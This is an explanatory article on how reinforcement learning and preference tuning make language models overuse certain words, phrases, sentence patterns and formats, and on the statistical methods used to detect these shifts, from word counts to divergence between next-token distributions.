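# Detecting and correcting distortions of word use that reinforcement learning causes in language models

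## What is a distribution artefact of reinforcement learning?

A language model writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on a very large amount of text, then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Much of this further training is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces responses, a person or a program scores them, and an update makes high-scoring responses more likely. As an unintended side effect, the model may also start using some word, phrase or format far more often than before. Such a side effect is called a distribution artefact. The best-known case is the verb "delve". In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) recount that observers soon noticed models overusing "delve", "intricate" and "realm", and that "delve" then suddenly became more common in scientific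 English.

### Tokens and next-token distributions

A language model predicts text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Given the text so far, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities form the next-token distribution. Software then samples from this distribution, which means it draws one token at random in proportion to the probabilities. It adds the token to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a 300-token response takes 300 draws.

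Because the model samples its words, the same prompt can lead to different responses, and you can't infer much from a single response about the probabilities behind it. Suppose that a typical response has five places where "delve" would fit, and that the model has a one in 2,000 chance of using the word at each. About two or three responses in a thousand will contain it. If training raises the chance to one in 100, about fifty in a thousand will. This is a twentyfold increase, but 95% of responses still don't contain the word.

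### The training stages

The first stage, pretraining, trains the model only to predict the next token of existing text. The result is called the base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook by Lambert (2025), illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, continued with the correct name, George W. Bush, then mentioned the governor of Florida and a senator from Arizona, and then produced fragments about an executive order, an internet gambling law and the calendar for 2009. It was continuing the text as a web page might.

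In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers collect example prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate them. The training objective is still next-token prediction, so each update pushes the model towards one particular text. For the 2006 prompt, an example might pair a similar question with a one-sentence answer. After training on enough examples, the model answers the question and stops.

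Preference-based fine-tuning starts with a person or another language model choosing the better of two responses to the same prompt. For the 2006 prompt, one response might give only the name, while another adds the dates of Bush's two terms. Both are true, so the choice is largely a matter of taste. Lambert describes this stage as mostly about style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

Developers commonly use the comparisons in one of two ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they first use them to train a reward model, usually a copy of the SFT model changed to output a single number for each response. Training pushes the chosen response's number above the rejected one's. The language model then generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning raises the probability of the tokens in the high-scoring ones. Direct preference optimisation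 (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the comparisons. Lambert presents DPO as another solution to the same optimisation problem, and Juzek and Ward group both methods under learning from human feedback.

A reward model's preferences depend on the pairs of responses used to train it. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a reward model trained on 66,000 pairs. An earlier DeepSeek model judged each pair four times, with the order of the two responses shuffled, and the developers kept only pairs in which one response won by a clear margin. They also kept the chosen and rejected responses comparable in length, because a reward model can otherwise learn to give long answers high scores. Developers could similarly balance how often a word appears in chosen and rejected responses, but only if someone had already thought to check that word.

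A reward model's score is a stand-in for people's judgement, and text can score well without being good. Training on the score alone would also drive out variety because, as *Express Your Doubts* (2025) points out, a language model would maximise its reward by putting all its probability on the single best-scoring response. Developers therefore add a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The penalty grows as the model's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, usually the model as it was when the training stage began. A coefficient, β, sets the strength of the penalty, and a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference model in pursuit of reward. In training its R1 models, DeepSeek-AI set β very low, at 0.001, and replaced the reference model with the current model every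 400 steps, so the penalty slowed the drift without tying the model to its starting point.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) scores answers with an automatic check. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers use it for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and computer code. For the 2006 prompt, a program could award one point if the answer contains "George W. Bush" and none otherwise, regardless of the rest of the answer. DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero with two such rewards of equal weight, one for a correct final answer and one for putting the reasoning between designated tags. DeepSeek-AI placed no condition on the reasoning itself.

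A model that has gone through the full sequence replies very differently to the 2006 prompt. Tülu 3 405B, an open model trained with SFT, preference tuning and RLVR, answered in two sentences, the first naming Bush and the second giving the dates of his terms. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, by contrast, went directly from the base model to RLVR, and *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book of practical lessons on reinforcement learning, notes that work with verifiable rewards often skips preference tuning. So it is worth checking whether a model had a preference stage before blaming raters for its habits.

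### Shifts and artefacts

A shift is any difference in output frequencies between a model before and after a stage of training. An artefact is a shift that training caused but nobody intended, and it may be harmful, harmless or useful.

The change from Llama's rambling continuation to Tülu's two sentences illustrates a very large shift that is not an artefact, because developers wanted it. Stray web-page text becomes rare, direct answers become common, and the response ends early.

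Juzek and Ward had two small Llama models, one base and one fine-tuned, continue the same scientific abstracts from 2020. The base model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words and the fine-tuned model used it 51.4 times. They regard such overuse as an accidental by-product of alignment, the effort to fit models to human expectations. Their comparison covers everything Meta did between the two models, including SFT and safety training, so it can't by itself show which stage caused the shift.

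Some artefacts may be useful. During the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, DeepSeek-AI saw a sudden rise in the word "wait" at points where the model went back over its own reasoning. The reward covered the final answer and the tags, so it did not directly reward the word. Over the whole run, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. This does not prove that "wait" helps, since the reasoning also grew longer and included more checking in the same period. But the word marks places where checking happens, so removing it merely because it is frequent could also remove some of the checking.

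A high frequency compared with human writing is weaker evidence still, because it doesn't show where the habit came from. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues, 2026) studied "rather than" in research papers on language processing. Its rate in 2026 papers was about seven times the 2019 rate, and two recent GPT models used it in every paper they wrote for the study. But when an 8-billion-parameter version of Tülu 3 wrote papers after each of its three post-training stages, it used the expression no more often after DPO or RLVR than after SFT. The researchers only conjecture that post-training is the source.

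### The levels at which shifts appear

Single words are the easiest to count. Besides "nuanced", one example is the verb "underscore", which Juzek and Ward found rose from 4.3 to 124.9 uses per million words.

Models may fall back on ready-made phrases. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) gives "I continued to learn and grow" as an example. In one of its comparisons, which used about seven million word sequences from a model and as many from human writers, 47% of the model's sequences were distinct, compared with 66% of the human writers'. The baseline (the text or model used for comparison) is human writing here, so part of the gap may predate any fine-tuning.

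A sentence pattern can become more frequent even when the words that fill it change each time. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin form of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models and found it 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense as in a collection of human texts. The human texts answered different prompts, so these ratios are rough. In five families of open models, the pattern was also denser after SFT than in the base model. It was denser still after DPO in the two families with a published DPO version. Counting individual words would not reveal this increase, because "not" and "but" are common everywhere.

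Formatting shifts are changes in the use of headings, lists, bold type and emojis. Lambert compares two answers to a question about sleep. An early model gives a single sentence of advice, while a modern answer has a stated goal, a numbered list, bullet points and a closing rule. A reward model can learn to prefer such formatting from very little data. In *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), a reward model favoured the version with a list 51% of the time. After the researchers added list-favouring examples amounting to 0.7% of the data, the figure rose to 77.5%. These figures measure the reward model's preferences, not changes in the writing of a language model trained with it.

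Reinforcement learning can also affect which language a model uses. DeepSeek-R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese within one chain of reasoning, which made it hard to read. DeepSeek-AI suggests this happened because the base model was trained on several languages, mainly these two. DeepSeek-R1-Zero was trained with RLVR, without preference data, whereas the fine-tuned Llama model in Juzek and Ward's comparison was trained with DPO.

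### Frequency, repetition and variety

Complaints that a model "keeps saying" something can refer to different faults. For example, "delve" might appear 40 times in 100 responses. If 40 responses use it once each, the word has become common across responses, but no single response looks odd. If four responses use it ten times each, the fault is repetition, and anyone who reads one of those four will notice it. Peng and colleagues separate the two faults by measuring the share of answers that contain the construction they study and the number of uses per answer among those that do. The overall density is the product of these two figures divided by the average answer length.

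Loss of variety is different from raised frequency and repetition. A model may give almost the same answer each time someone asks it a particular question, yet every word in that answer could be ordinary, and word counts over thousands of different prompts could be normal. Preference tuning also seems to reduce variety. Peng and colleagues cite 2024 work by Kirk and colleagues, which found that it narrows the range of model outputs. Measuring raised frequency requires many prompts and a baseline, measuring repetition requires looking within each response, and measuring variety requires several responses to the same prompt.

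### Why one response is not enough

A careful writer might choose the word "delve", so a response that contains it is not wrong. The same is true of most of the forms above. Peng and colleagues examined 307 uses of the Mandarin construction in context, using a language model to label them and then auditing the labels. Only four uses were defective, meaning they rejected something true, misattributed a view or disrupted the reader's understanding. Over half were unneeded, which is a milder complaint and takes some argument to establish for any given sentence.

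Zamaraeva and colleagues measured how a mild fault adds up when it is repeated. Two of them read uses of "rather than" without knowing which set of papers each came from. In papers from 2026, one reader found 11.5% of the uses annoying and the other 8.3%, and they seldom agreed on which. The median 2026 paper has six uses. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying the first reader, independently of the others, such a paper has about a 52% chance of doing so at least once. Across all the 2026 papers, they estimated that 51% had at least one use that would annoy the first reader and 42% had at least one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1% or less of papers from 2019.

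OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the same problem from the developer's side: one "little goblin" in an answer could be harmless, even charming, and the habit became hard to miss only over several generations of models. This is a particular problem for preference-based training, because a rater compares two responses and a reward model usually scores one at a time. Neither sees the model's other responses, so a word that slightly improves each response can be rewarded every time, however tiresome it has become across all of them.

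## How are changes in word and phrase frequency counted?

The basic method is to have two models write a large amount of text from the same prompts, count every word in both sets and compare how frequently each word appears. Juzek and Ward compared the Base version of Llama 3.2 3B with its fine-tuned version, Instruct.

### Comparing two versions of a model

They started with 10,000 random 2020 abstracts from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers. Language models were not yet widely available then, so people almost certainly wrote the abstracts. Dropping those with fewer than 40 words left 9,853. They cut each abstract in half and gave both models the first half with an instruction to continue the article. They stopped any continuation that reached twice the length of the input.

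Some continuations repeated a sentence over and over, and others finished the abstract and then commented on it. Juzek and Ward used GPT-4o to remove the repetition and commentary, which left about 2.3 million words from Base and 2.2 million from Instruct.

A tagging program then labeled each word with its part of speech and its lemma, or dictionary form, so "delve" and "delves" counted as one word, but "run" the verb and "run" the noun were counted separately. For each tagged lemma, Juzek and Ward calculated the uses per million words in both sets and the percentage increase from Base to Instruct. They also ran a chi-square test, which checks whether two counts differ by more than chance would usually produce.

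| Lemma | Base, per million | Instruct, per million | Increase | Implied uses, Base and Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nuanced (adjective) | 0.6 | 51.4 | 8,343% | 1 and 91 |
| firstly (adverb) | 2.4 | 119.2 | 4,794% | 4 and 211 |
| reliance (noun) | 1.2 | 40.1 | 3,194% | 2 and 71 |
| underscore (verb) | 4.3 | 124.9 | 2,829% | 7 and 221 |
| radar (noun) | 0.6 | 16.4 | 2,591% | 1 and 29 |
| secondly (adverb) | 6.1 | 103.4 | 1,598% | 10 and 183 |

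The last column is a reconstruction. All the Base rates that Juzek and Ward list are multiples of about 0.61, so 0.61 per million is almost certainly one use. (In 2.3 million words, one use would be 0.43 per million, so the rates seem to come from a smaller count of about 1.6 million.)

Instruct used 814 words significantly more than Base did. Juzek and Ward then compared Instruct's text with the human-written second halves of the abstracts, and 813 of the 814 words were also significantly more common in Instruct's text. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both comparisons use the same Instruct text. A word that Instruct used unusually often in this sample by chance would probably pass both. A better check is that 28 of 32 words that earlier research had reported as overused were also among the words Instruct used more often.

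### Rare words

The 8,343% increase for "nuanced" depends on a single use by Base. If Base had used the word three times, which could easily happen in another sample, the increase would have been about 2,700%. The chi-square statistic would have fallen only from about 82 to about 76, still far above the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. So Instruct clearly uses "nuanced" more than Base does, but this sample can't establish whether it uses the word thirty or eighty times as often.

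The same problem affects the ranking. Fourteen of the words in Juzek and Ward's table of largest increases have a Base rate of 0.6, so they probably rank high partly because Base happened to use them only once. If Base never uses a word, the percentage is undefined because calculating it would mean dividing by zero.

Subtracting the rates avoids the division but has the opposite fault of favoring very common words, whose rates can differ by large amounts just from sampling. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin’ Words*, looked for the words that separate Democrats from Republicans in US Senate speeches on abortion. When they subtracted one party's rate from the other's, "to" came out as the most Democratic word and "the" as the most Republican. Deleting common words is a poor fix, because that would also delete "her", which matters in a debate about abortion.

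Monroe and colleagues recommend shrinkage, which pulls each estimate towards a prior expectation and pulls hardest where there is little data. One common version adds imaginary uses, called pseudo-counts, to the real ones before comparing the two sets. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) gives the formula as

δ = log[(y₁ + α) / (n₁ + α₀ − y₁ − α)] − log[(y₂ + α) / (n₂ + α₀ − y₂ − α)]

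Here y₁ and y₂ are the word's counts in the two sets, n₁ and n₂ are the total numbers of words, α is the word's pseudo-count, and α₀ is the sum of the pseudo-counts for the whole vocabulary. Each fraction is the word's odds, meaning its count divided by the count of all other words. For rare words, the odds are nearly the same as the rate.

Suppose the prior is a million words of ordinary abstracts in which "nuanced" appears five times. Adding these words to both sets gives Base 6 uses in 2.64 million words and Instruct 96 in 2.77 million, a ratio of about 15. If Base had three real uses instead of one, the smoothed ratio would fall only to about 11, while the raw ratio would fall from 84 to 28. The smoothed ratio is also lower than the raw one because the prior pulls extreme ratios based on very few uses toward 1.

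Dividing δ by its standard deviation gives a z-score, which measures the difference relative to its uncertainty. The variance is roughly 1/(y₁ + α) + 1/(y₂ + α), so small counts make the uncertainty large. "Nuanced" has a z-score of about 6.5 with one use in Base and 6.6 with three. If Instruct uses a word five times and Base never uses it, the raw ratio is infinite, but with a pseudo-count of one the z-score is only 1.6, below the usual threshold of about 2.

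The choice of prior affects the result. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents* gives every word the same small pseudo-count. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) instead uses the word's actual count in a background collection, which pulls each word's estimated frequency towards its normal rate. The second approach is usually more sensible for a vocabulary that includes both very common words, such as "the", and rarer ones, such as "nuanced". However, a very large background collection can outweigh the data, so its counts may need to be scaled down.

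A z-score doesn't measure the size of a shift. Juzek and Ward mention that "of" rose by only 2%. If "of" makes up 4% of the words in an abstract, that rise would have a z-score of nearly 4, which is statistically significant, but no reader would notice it. Anyone looking for artefacts therefore needs the z-score to decide whether a shift is real and the smoothed ratio to judge whether it is big.

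### Testing thousands of words

At a 5% significance level, a test will give a significant result about 5% of the time even when there is no real difference. If a researcher tests 10,000 words that the two models use equally often, about 500 will look significant by chance.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 10,000 words, a result must have a p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large) below 0.000005. "Nuanced" passes easily. A word with one use in Base and eight in Instruct has a p-value of about 0.026, which is below the uncorrected threshold of 0.05 but above the corrected one.

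Bonferroni is strict and will miss some real shifts. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the expected share of false findings. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the last one that is no greater than the chosen limit times its rank divided by the number of tests. It keeps that word and every word ranked before it. At a 5% limit, one would expect a list of 814 words to contain at most about 40 false findings. Juzek and Ward report neither correction, which matters little for the words at the top of their list but leaves those near the threshold doubtful.

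Another safeguard is to repeat the comparison on different material. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents* calculates separate z-scores on two benchmarks and ranks each word by the lower one, so a word ranks high only if it stands out on both.

### Using human writing as the baseline

Companies often don't release the base model, so human text may be the only baseline available. In *Antislop*, Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025) used human text to list overused phrases for a system that suppresses them. Each model wrote 2,000 responses to creative writing prompts from Reddit. For each word and each two- or three-word phrase, they divided its frequency in the model's responses by its frequency in human text. They left out very common words such as "against" and "his" when extracting phrases, so "heart hammered ribs" stands for something like "his heart hammered against his ribs".

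In the output of gemma-3-12b, an open Google model, the name "Elara" was 85,513 times as frequent as in the human baseline. "Unsettlingly" was 3,833 times as frequent and "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times. Hardly anyone uses "Elara" in ordinary English, so the ratio has a tiny denominator and can be this large even if the model wrote the name far fewer than 85,513 times.

Paech and colleagues also used different baselines for words and phrases. They compared single-word frequencies with those in wordfreq, a library of general word frequencies, and phrase frequencies with those in Reddit fiction and old books from Project Gutenberg. A human short story would also contain more "stammered" and "shimmered" than general English does, so the single-word ratios partly reflect the difference between fiction and other writing. The phrase ratios are somewhat fairer because they mostly compare fiction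 with fiction.

The ratios for sentence patterns are smaller. Paech and colleagues found "It's not X, it's Y" up to 6.3 times as often in some models' output as in human writing. They counted it with regular expressions, search patterns that allow for different words in the gaps. Although 6.3 is far below 85,513, human writers already use the pattern fairly often, so a sixfold increase can add many more noticeable sentences than a huge increase in a very rare word.

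None of these ratios can isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. Suppose a phrase appears once per million words in human writing, six times in the base model's output, twelve times after SFT and still twelve times after reinforcement learning. The final model uses the phrase twelve times as often as human writers do, although reinforcement learning didn't change its frequency. The ratio would be the same if reinforcement learning had reduced the frequency from fifteen to twelve.

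Comparing a base model with its Instruct version excludes word preferences the base model already had, but not the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Measuring the effect of reinforcement learning alone requires checkpoints from just before and just after that stage, like the Tülu 3 checkpoints that Zamaraeva and colleagues used.

### Excess vocabulary in published text

When people use models to write, the models' patterns of word use also appear in published text. Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, without generating any model text. They borrowed the idea from studies of excess deaths, which compare deaths in a pandemic year with the number expected from earlier years.

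"Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary" calculates the share of PubMed abstracts containing each word in each year, using 15.1 million abstracts from 2010 to 2024. It adds one to both the number of abstracts with the word and the total, which prevents division by zero. The expected share for 2024 is the 2022 share plus twice the rise from 2021 to 2022, or just the 2022 share if there was no rise. The calculation skips 2023 because ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could already have affected that year's abstracts.

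Kobak and colleagues then compared the share of abstracts containing each word with the expected share. They used the ratio of the two to find rare words with excess use, such as "delves" (28.0) and "underscores" (13.8). They used the difference to find common words such as "potential", whose share was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected. If chatbots caused that whole excess, they were used on at least 5.2% of the abstracts.

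Many abstracts written with a language model won't contain the word "potential", so Kobak and colleagues combined words into sets. A set of 291 rarer words gave an excess of 13.6 percentage points, and a separate set of ten common words gave 13.4. They concluded that authors had used language models on at least 13.5% of 2024 abstracts. They found 379 style words with excess use that year.

A 2026 follow-up shows how far this lower bound can fall short. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, point out that the simple difference ignores model-written texts that would have contained the word anyway. Let h be the share of human texts with the word, m the share of model-assisted texts with it, and u the share of texts that are model-assisted. The observed share q is then

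q = (1 − u)h + um, so u = (q − h) / (m − h)

Nobody can directly observe m, the share of model-assisted texts that contain a marker word, but it can't be more than 1. The share of all texts that are model-assisted, u, must therefore be at least (q − h)/(1 − h). In December 2025, 50% of abstracts in Holzwarth and colleagues' collection contained "these" (q), against an expected 33% (h). The simple difference, q − h, gives a lower bound of 17%, while the new formula gives 0.17/0.67, or about 25%. With a large enough set of marker words, almost every model-assisted text contains at least one, so m is close to 1 and they treat the bound as an estimate of u.

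They applied this to 1.19 million open-access biomedical papers and estimated that 68% of abstracts and 89% of full papers from December 2025 showed signs of model-assisted writing or editing. They estimated 31% for 2024 abstracts, more than double the earlier estimate, though the two collections of papers also differ.

The newer estimates assume that human word use kept following a straight line drawn through 2018 to 2022 and extended three years. By 2025, some people may have picked up the words that models overuse, while others avoid them on purpose. Holzwarth and colleagues think these effects are small and note that surveys of researchers give similar levels of model use, but the assumption becomes less reliable every year.

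Excess vocabulary has a more basic limitation for studying training, which is that it cannot identify which training stage led a model to overuse a word. A word can become more common in journals because chatbots use it more or because more authors use chatbots, and the method does not distinguish between models. It is still a good source of words to test, and it reflects the prompts that scientists actually use.

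### Other reasons why counts differ

A word can become more frequent because of a text's topic rather than its style. Juzek and Ward found that "radar" rose because several of the abstracts were about radar, and the Instruct model kept to that topic in its continuations while the Base model did not. "Theanine", a substance found in tea, is probably on their list for a similar reason. The frequency ratio alone can't distinguish topic from style. In Kobak and colleagues' data, "zika" had a ratio of 40.4 in 2017, higher than that of "delves" in 2024. They therefore labelled words as content or style by hand, without seeing the year in which each had been unusually frequent.

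A chi-square test makes the problem worse because it treats each use of a word as independent. Twenty-nine uses of "radar" in three continuations are closer to three pieces of evidence than to 29. Counting the texts that contain a word helps, as does Paech and colleagues' rule of accepting a word only if it appears in responses to at least three prompts.

A list of overrepresented words from one genre does not fully apply to another. Paech and colleagues found "flickered" among the 120 most overrepresented words for 66 of the 67 models they profiled, but they warn that lists from fiction will differ from lists for professional writing. For example, an audit based on stories could miss "underscore".

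Text length matters most when researchers count the texts that contain a word instead of counting every occurrence. If a model uses a word once per thousand words on average, about 22% of its 250-word texts will contain it, but about 63% of its 1,000-word texts will. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis on random 255-word passages, and their December 2025 estimate for methods sections dropped from 54% to 32%. Rates per million words avoid this problem, but length still affects the rates of words that belong to a certain part of a text. A model that writes shorter abstracts will have a higher rate of "in conclusion" even if it uses the phrase once in each.

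The prompt can considerably change the measured result. Holzwarth and colleagues compare two earlier studies that prompted language models to find out which words they favour, then estimated model use in the same computer science abstracts from early 2024. One study estimated 35% and the other 18%. Juzek and Ward gave a base model and a fine-tuned model the same prompt wording, but a base model continues an instruction as text, while a fine-tuned model responds to it as a request. This difference may account for part of the measured shift.

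Sampling settings also affect the counts, so the same change in a model can produce different changes in word frequency. One such setting, temperature, sharpens or flattens the next-token distribution before the software draws a token. At temperature 1 the probabilities stay as they are, and at 0.5 the software squares them and rescales them to add up to one. Suppose a model chooses between "nuanced" and "subtle", and training raises the probability of "nuanced" from 40% to 60%. At temperature 1, the word becomes 1.5 times as common. At 0.5, its probability goes from 31% to 69%, which makes it 2.25 times as common. At temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token, the word goes from never appearing to always appearing.

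Paech and colleagues' published settings for gemma-3-12b use temperature 1 but allow only the 50 most likely tokens at each step, and exclude any token with less than 1% of the top token's probability. These limits remove many of the unusual choices that make human writing varied. Juzek and Ward's paper doesn't give a temperature.

Finally, processing can change the words before they are counted. GPT-4o returned the full text of each cleaned continuation, so it could have reworded sentences as well as deleting comments, and it uses some words unusually often. Deleting repeated sentences also lowers the count of every word in them, which affects whichever model repeats itself more. A program could check for rewording by comparing each text before and after cleaning and rejecting any cleaned version with new words.

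The tagger also makes mistakes. Juzek and Ward's table lists both the adjective "nuanced" and the verb "nuance", which rose from 0.6 to 39 uses per million. Scientists rarely use "nuance" as a verb, so the tagger probably labeled many instances of the adjective as the verb's past tense and split one large shift into two.

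## How are the models' next-token probabilities compared?

Researchers who can run both models can read their next-token probabilities directly instead of estimating them from word counts. They give both models the same partial text, called a prefix, and compare the probabilities that each assigns to every possible next token.

Comparing next-token probabilities reveals shifts that a word count could easily miss. In the earlier "delve" example, a hundred responses would contain about five uses after training and probably none before, which is weak evidence about any single word. The probabilities at one position in the text show the twentyfold rise without any sampling.

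A shared prefix also removes the effect of earlier differences between the texts, such as the difference in topic that made "radar" more frequent in Juzek and Ward's counts.

The drawback of comparing probabilities is that it requires access to both models, whereas counting words requires only the finished text. Researchers must be able to run each model on any prefix and see its probabilities for most of the vocabulary, which usually means having the weights. The two models must also split text into tokens in the same way, or their probabilities refer to different units.

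### Ranking the tuned model's choice

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced a simple version of the comparison. The tuned model first answers a question by greedy decoding, which means always taking its most likely token. At each position in the answer, the base model receives the question and the answer so far, and ranks all tokens by probability. The position is unshifted if the tuned model's token ranks first, marginal if it ranks second or third, and shifted if it ranks lower.

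Lin and colleagues compared Llama 2 7B with its Chat version on 1,000 prompts. On average, 77.7% of positions were unshifted, 14.5% were marginal and 7.8% were shifted. Elsewhere they give a lower range for shifted positions, 5% to 7%, for this pair and two others. The shifted tokens mostly reflected style or caution, such as "Thank", "However" and "cannot". In an answer about a dog breed, the name "Chihuahua" and the facts about its size were mostly at unshifted positions.

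An unshifted token may still appear because of training. For example, once the tuned model has started a numbered list, the base model will also give a high probability to "2" after the first item. Counting tokens would show more numerals throughout the answer, while the rank method would show one shift, at the start of the list. The two results are compatible, but the rank method is more useful for finding where the change began.

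Disagreements are also more common where the base model is unsure. *Nudging* (2024) applied a similar rank comparison to pairs such as OLMo 7B and its instruction-tuned version. The base model's top token had a probability below 0.5 at only 11% of positions, but these positions included over 80% of those where alignment had changed the choice of token.

Llama 2 Chat went through both SFT and RLHF, so its figures combine the effects of both. *The Imitation Game* (Zhang, Liao and colleagues, 2026) used the same categories to compare SFT with GRPO (group relative policy optimization). GRPO is a reinforcement learning algorithm that generates several responses to each prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. The main reward was an automatic check of the final answer, so the GRPO training was a form of RLVR.

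| Training | Unshifted | Marginal | Shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 78.9% | 15.6% | 5.5% |
| GRPO | 95.1% | 4.8% | 0.2% |

In a 1,000-token answer, these rates would give about 55 shifted positions after SFT and two after GRPO. But the runs differed in more than the type of training. SFT used a learning rate five times as high and ran for about 1,500 steps, compared with 190 for GRPO, and only GRPO had a KL penalty. The starting models had already been instruction-tuned, so they were not strictly base models, and the table shows only what the additional training changed.

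### Measuring the whole distribution

The rank method looks at one token per position and ignores how far its probability moved. Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence compares the full distributions. If P is the base model's distribution and Q the tuned model's, the first step is to average them:

M = ½(P + Q)

JS divergence is then the average of their Kullback–Leibler divergences from M:

JS(P, Q) = ½ Σ P(v) ln[P(v) / M(v)] + ½ Σ Q(v) ln[Q(v) / M(v)]

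Each sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. With natural logarithms, the result is in nats and ranges from 0, for identical distributions, to ln 2 (about 0.693), for distributions with no token in common. Swapping the two models doesn't change the result. Ordinary KL divergence can change when the models are swapped and has no upper bound. It becomes infinite if the second distribution gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the first.

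Suppose the base model gives "explore", "examine" and "delve" probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the tuned model gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5. The averages are 0.45, 0.25 and 0.3. The base model's KL divergence from this average is about 0.117 and the tuned model's is about 0.089, so the JS divergence is about 0.103 nats.

The tuned model's top choice, "delve", ranks third in the base model, so the rank method classes the position as marginal. But *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study by Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team, treats a JS divergence above 0.1 as high, and the divergence at this position is just above that threshold. The table gives two more invented cases.

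| Probability of "delve" | Ratio | Rank category | JS divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% to 50% | 5 | marginal | 0.103 |
| 40% to 95% | 2.4 | unshifted | 0.195 |
| 0.05% to 1% | 20 | unshifted | 0.003 |

In the second case, "explore" falls from 35% to 3% and "examine" from 25% to 2%. The rank method detects no shift because "delve" was already the base model's first choice, even though the alternatives have almost disappeared. The third case is the twentyfold rise described earlier, with all other words keeping their relative proportions. Both methods miss it because the top token stays the same and the divergence is tiny, with 99% of the probability still on other words. A position with near-zero JS divergence can therefore still contribute to a word's overuse if the word was rare to begin with.

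### Where RLVR changes the probabilities

The Qwen Pilot Team compared Qwen2.5-32B, a base model, with two versions of it trained by RLVR. SimpleRL used GRPO with fairly tight limits on each update. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, had no KL penalty and let each update raise a token's probability further. Each trained model wrote 32 solutions to every problem in AIME 2024, and the team calculated the JS divergence between its next-token probabilities and the base model's at every token.

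Even without a penalty for changing predictions, divergence was near zero at more than 83% of positions under DAPO and more than 98% under SimpleRL. The team also trained a smaller model with two different limits on upward changes. The tighter limit led to fewer divergent positions but larger divergences at the extremes.

SFT on the same 32-billion-parameter model produced many more high-divergence positions, so not all fine-tuning produces sparse changes. This difference is in the same direction as Zhang and colleagues' result, although neither comparison provides evidence about preference data.

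Average divergence under RLVR was highest near the beginning of a response, fell in the middle and rose slightly at the end. The team links the early peak to choices about how to approach the problem, and the later rise to formatting the answer and stopping. Individual responses were much less regular than the average, with isolated peaks throughout. After SFT, divergence was also highest near the start but stayed elevated across the whole response.

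Divergence depended more on context than on the token itself. "The" was among the most frequent tokens at high-divergence positions, but most of its occurrences had low divergence. A very common word will appear often in almost any group of positions, so its frequency at high-divergence positions isn't evidence that training favoured it in general. Looking for shared features of the contexts where a word's probability rose is more informative.

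The two measures often disagreed in these results. At positions with a JS divergence above 0.1, the trained model's top token was already the base model's top token about 30% of the time. It was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time under DAPO and over 90% under SimpleRL, so the rank method would class fewer than a fifth of these positions as shifted. Training mostly changed the balance among tokens that were already likely under the base model. By swapping tokens between the models, the team confirmed that these changes affected accuracy.

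These percentages depend on the kind of text. Numerals and operators dominated the low-divergence tokens, and a mathematical solution has many more places than an essay where only one symbol makes sense. The team found similar sparsity on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but those also have answers that a program can check. The results don't establish that preference-based training, which rewards the wording itself, changes as few predictions.

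### Measurements after preference training

The closest equivalent is in *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025), which compared a DPO-trained Llama 3 8B model to the SFT checkpoint it started from, so any difference between the two comes from the preference stage. The paper estimated the KL divergence between their next-token distributions at each token position, using 1,000 instructions from two general-purpose datasets. The divergence was high in the first tokens and much lower later on.

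The Qwen Pilot Team found the same early concentration under RLVR. However, Qi and colleagues report averages by position, not the share of positions near zero, so their result can't be compared with the 83% and 98%. They also used KL divergence, which has no upper limit, so a few large changes can dominate an average.

The decline has at least two possible explanations. Qi and colleagues favour the first, which is that a model mostly learns from preference data how to begin a response. They found that a reward model trained on only the first 40% of each response did slightly better on a standard test than one trained on full responses (76.35% against 75.85%). The second is that the beginning makes the rest predictable. If the DPO model opens with a cheerful sentence and a heading, the SFT model may continue in the same manner. Divergence at token 200 could then be low even if the SFT model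 would not have written that text by itself.

Comparing DPO and RLVR directly would not be difficult. Researchers could calculate the JS divergence between the Tülu 3 checkpoints before and after each stage, using the same essays, answers and solutions, and see whether DPO changes more positions than RLVR does.

### Recovering what fine-tuning taught

Divergence shows where two models differ, but it doesn't directly give a list of favoured words. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) produces such a list from logits, the raw token scores that are converted into probabilities. For each token at each position, it subtracts the original model's logit from the fine-tuned model's.

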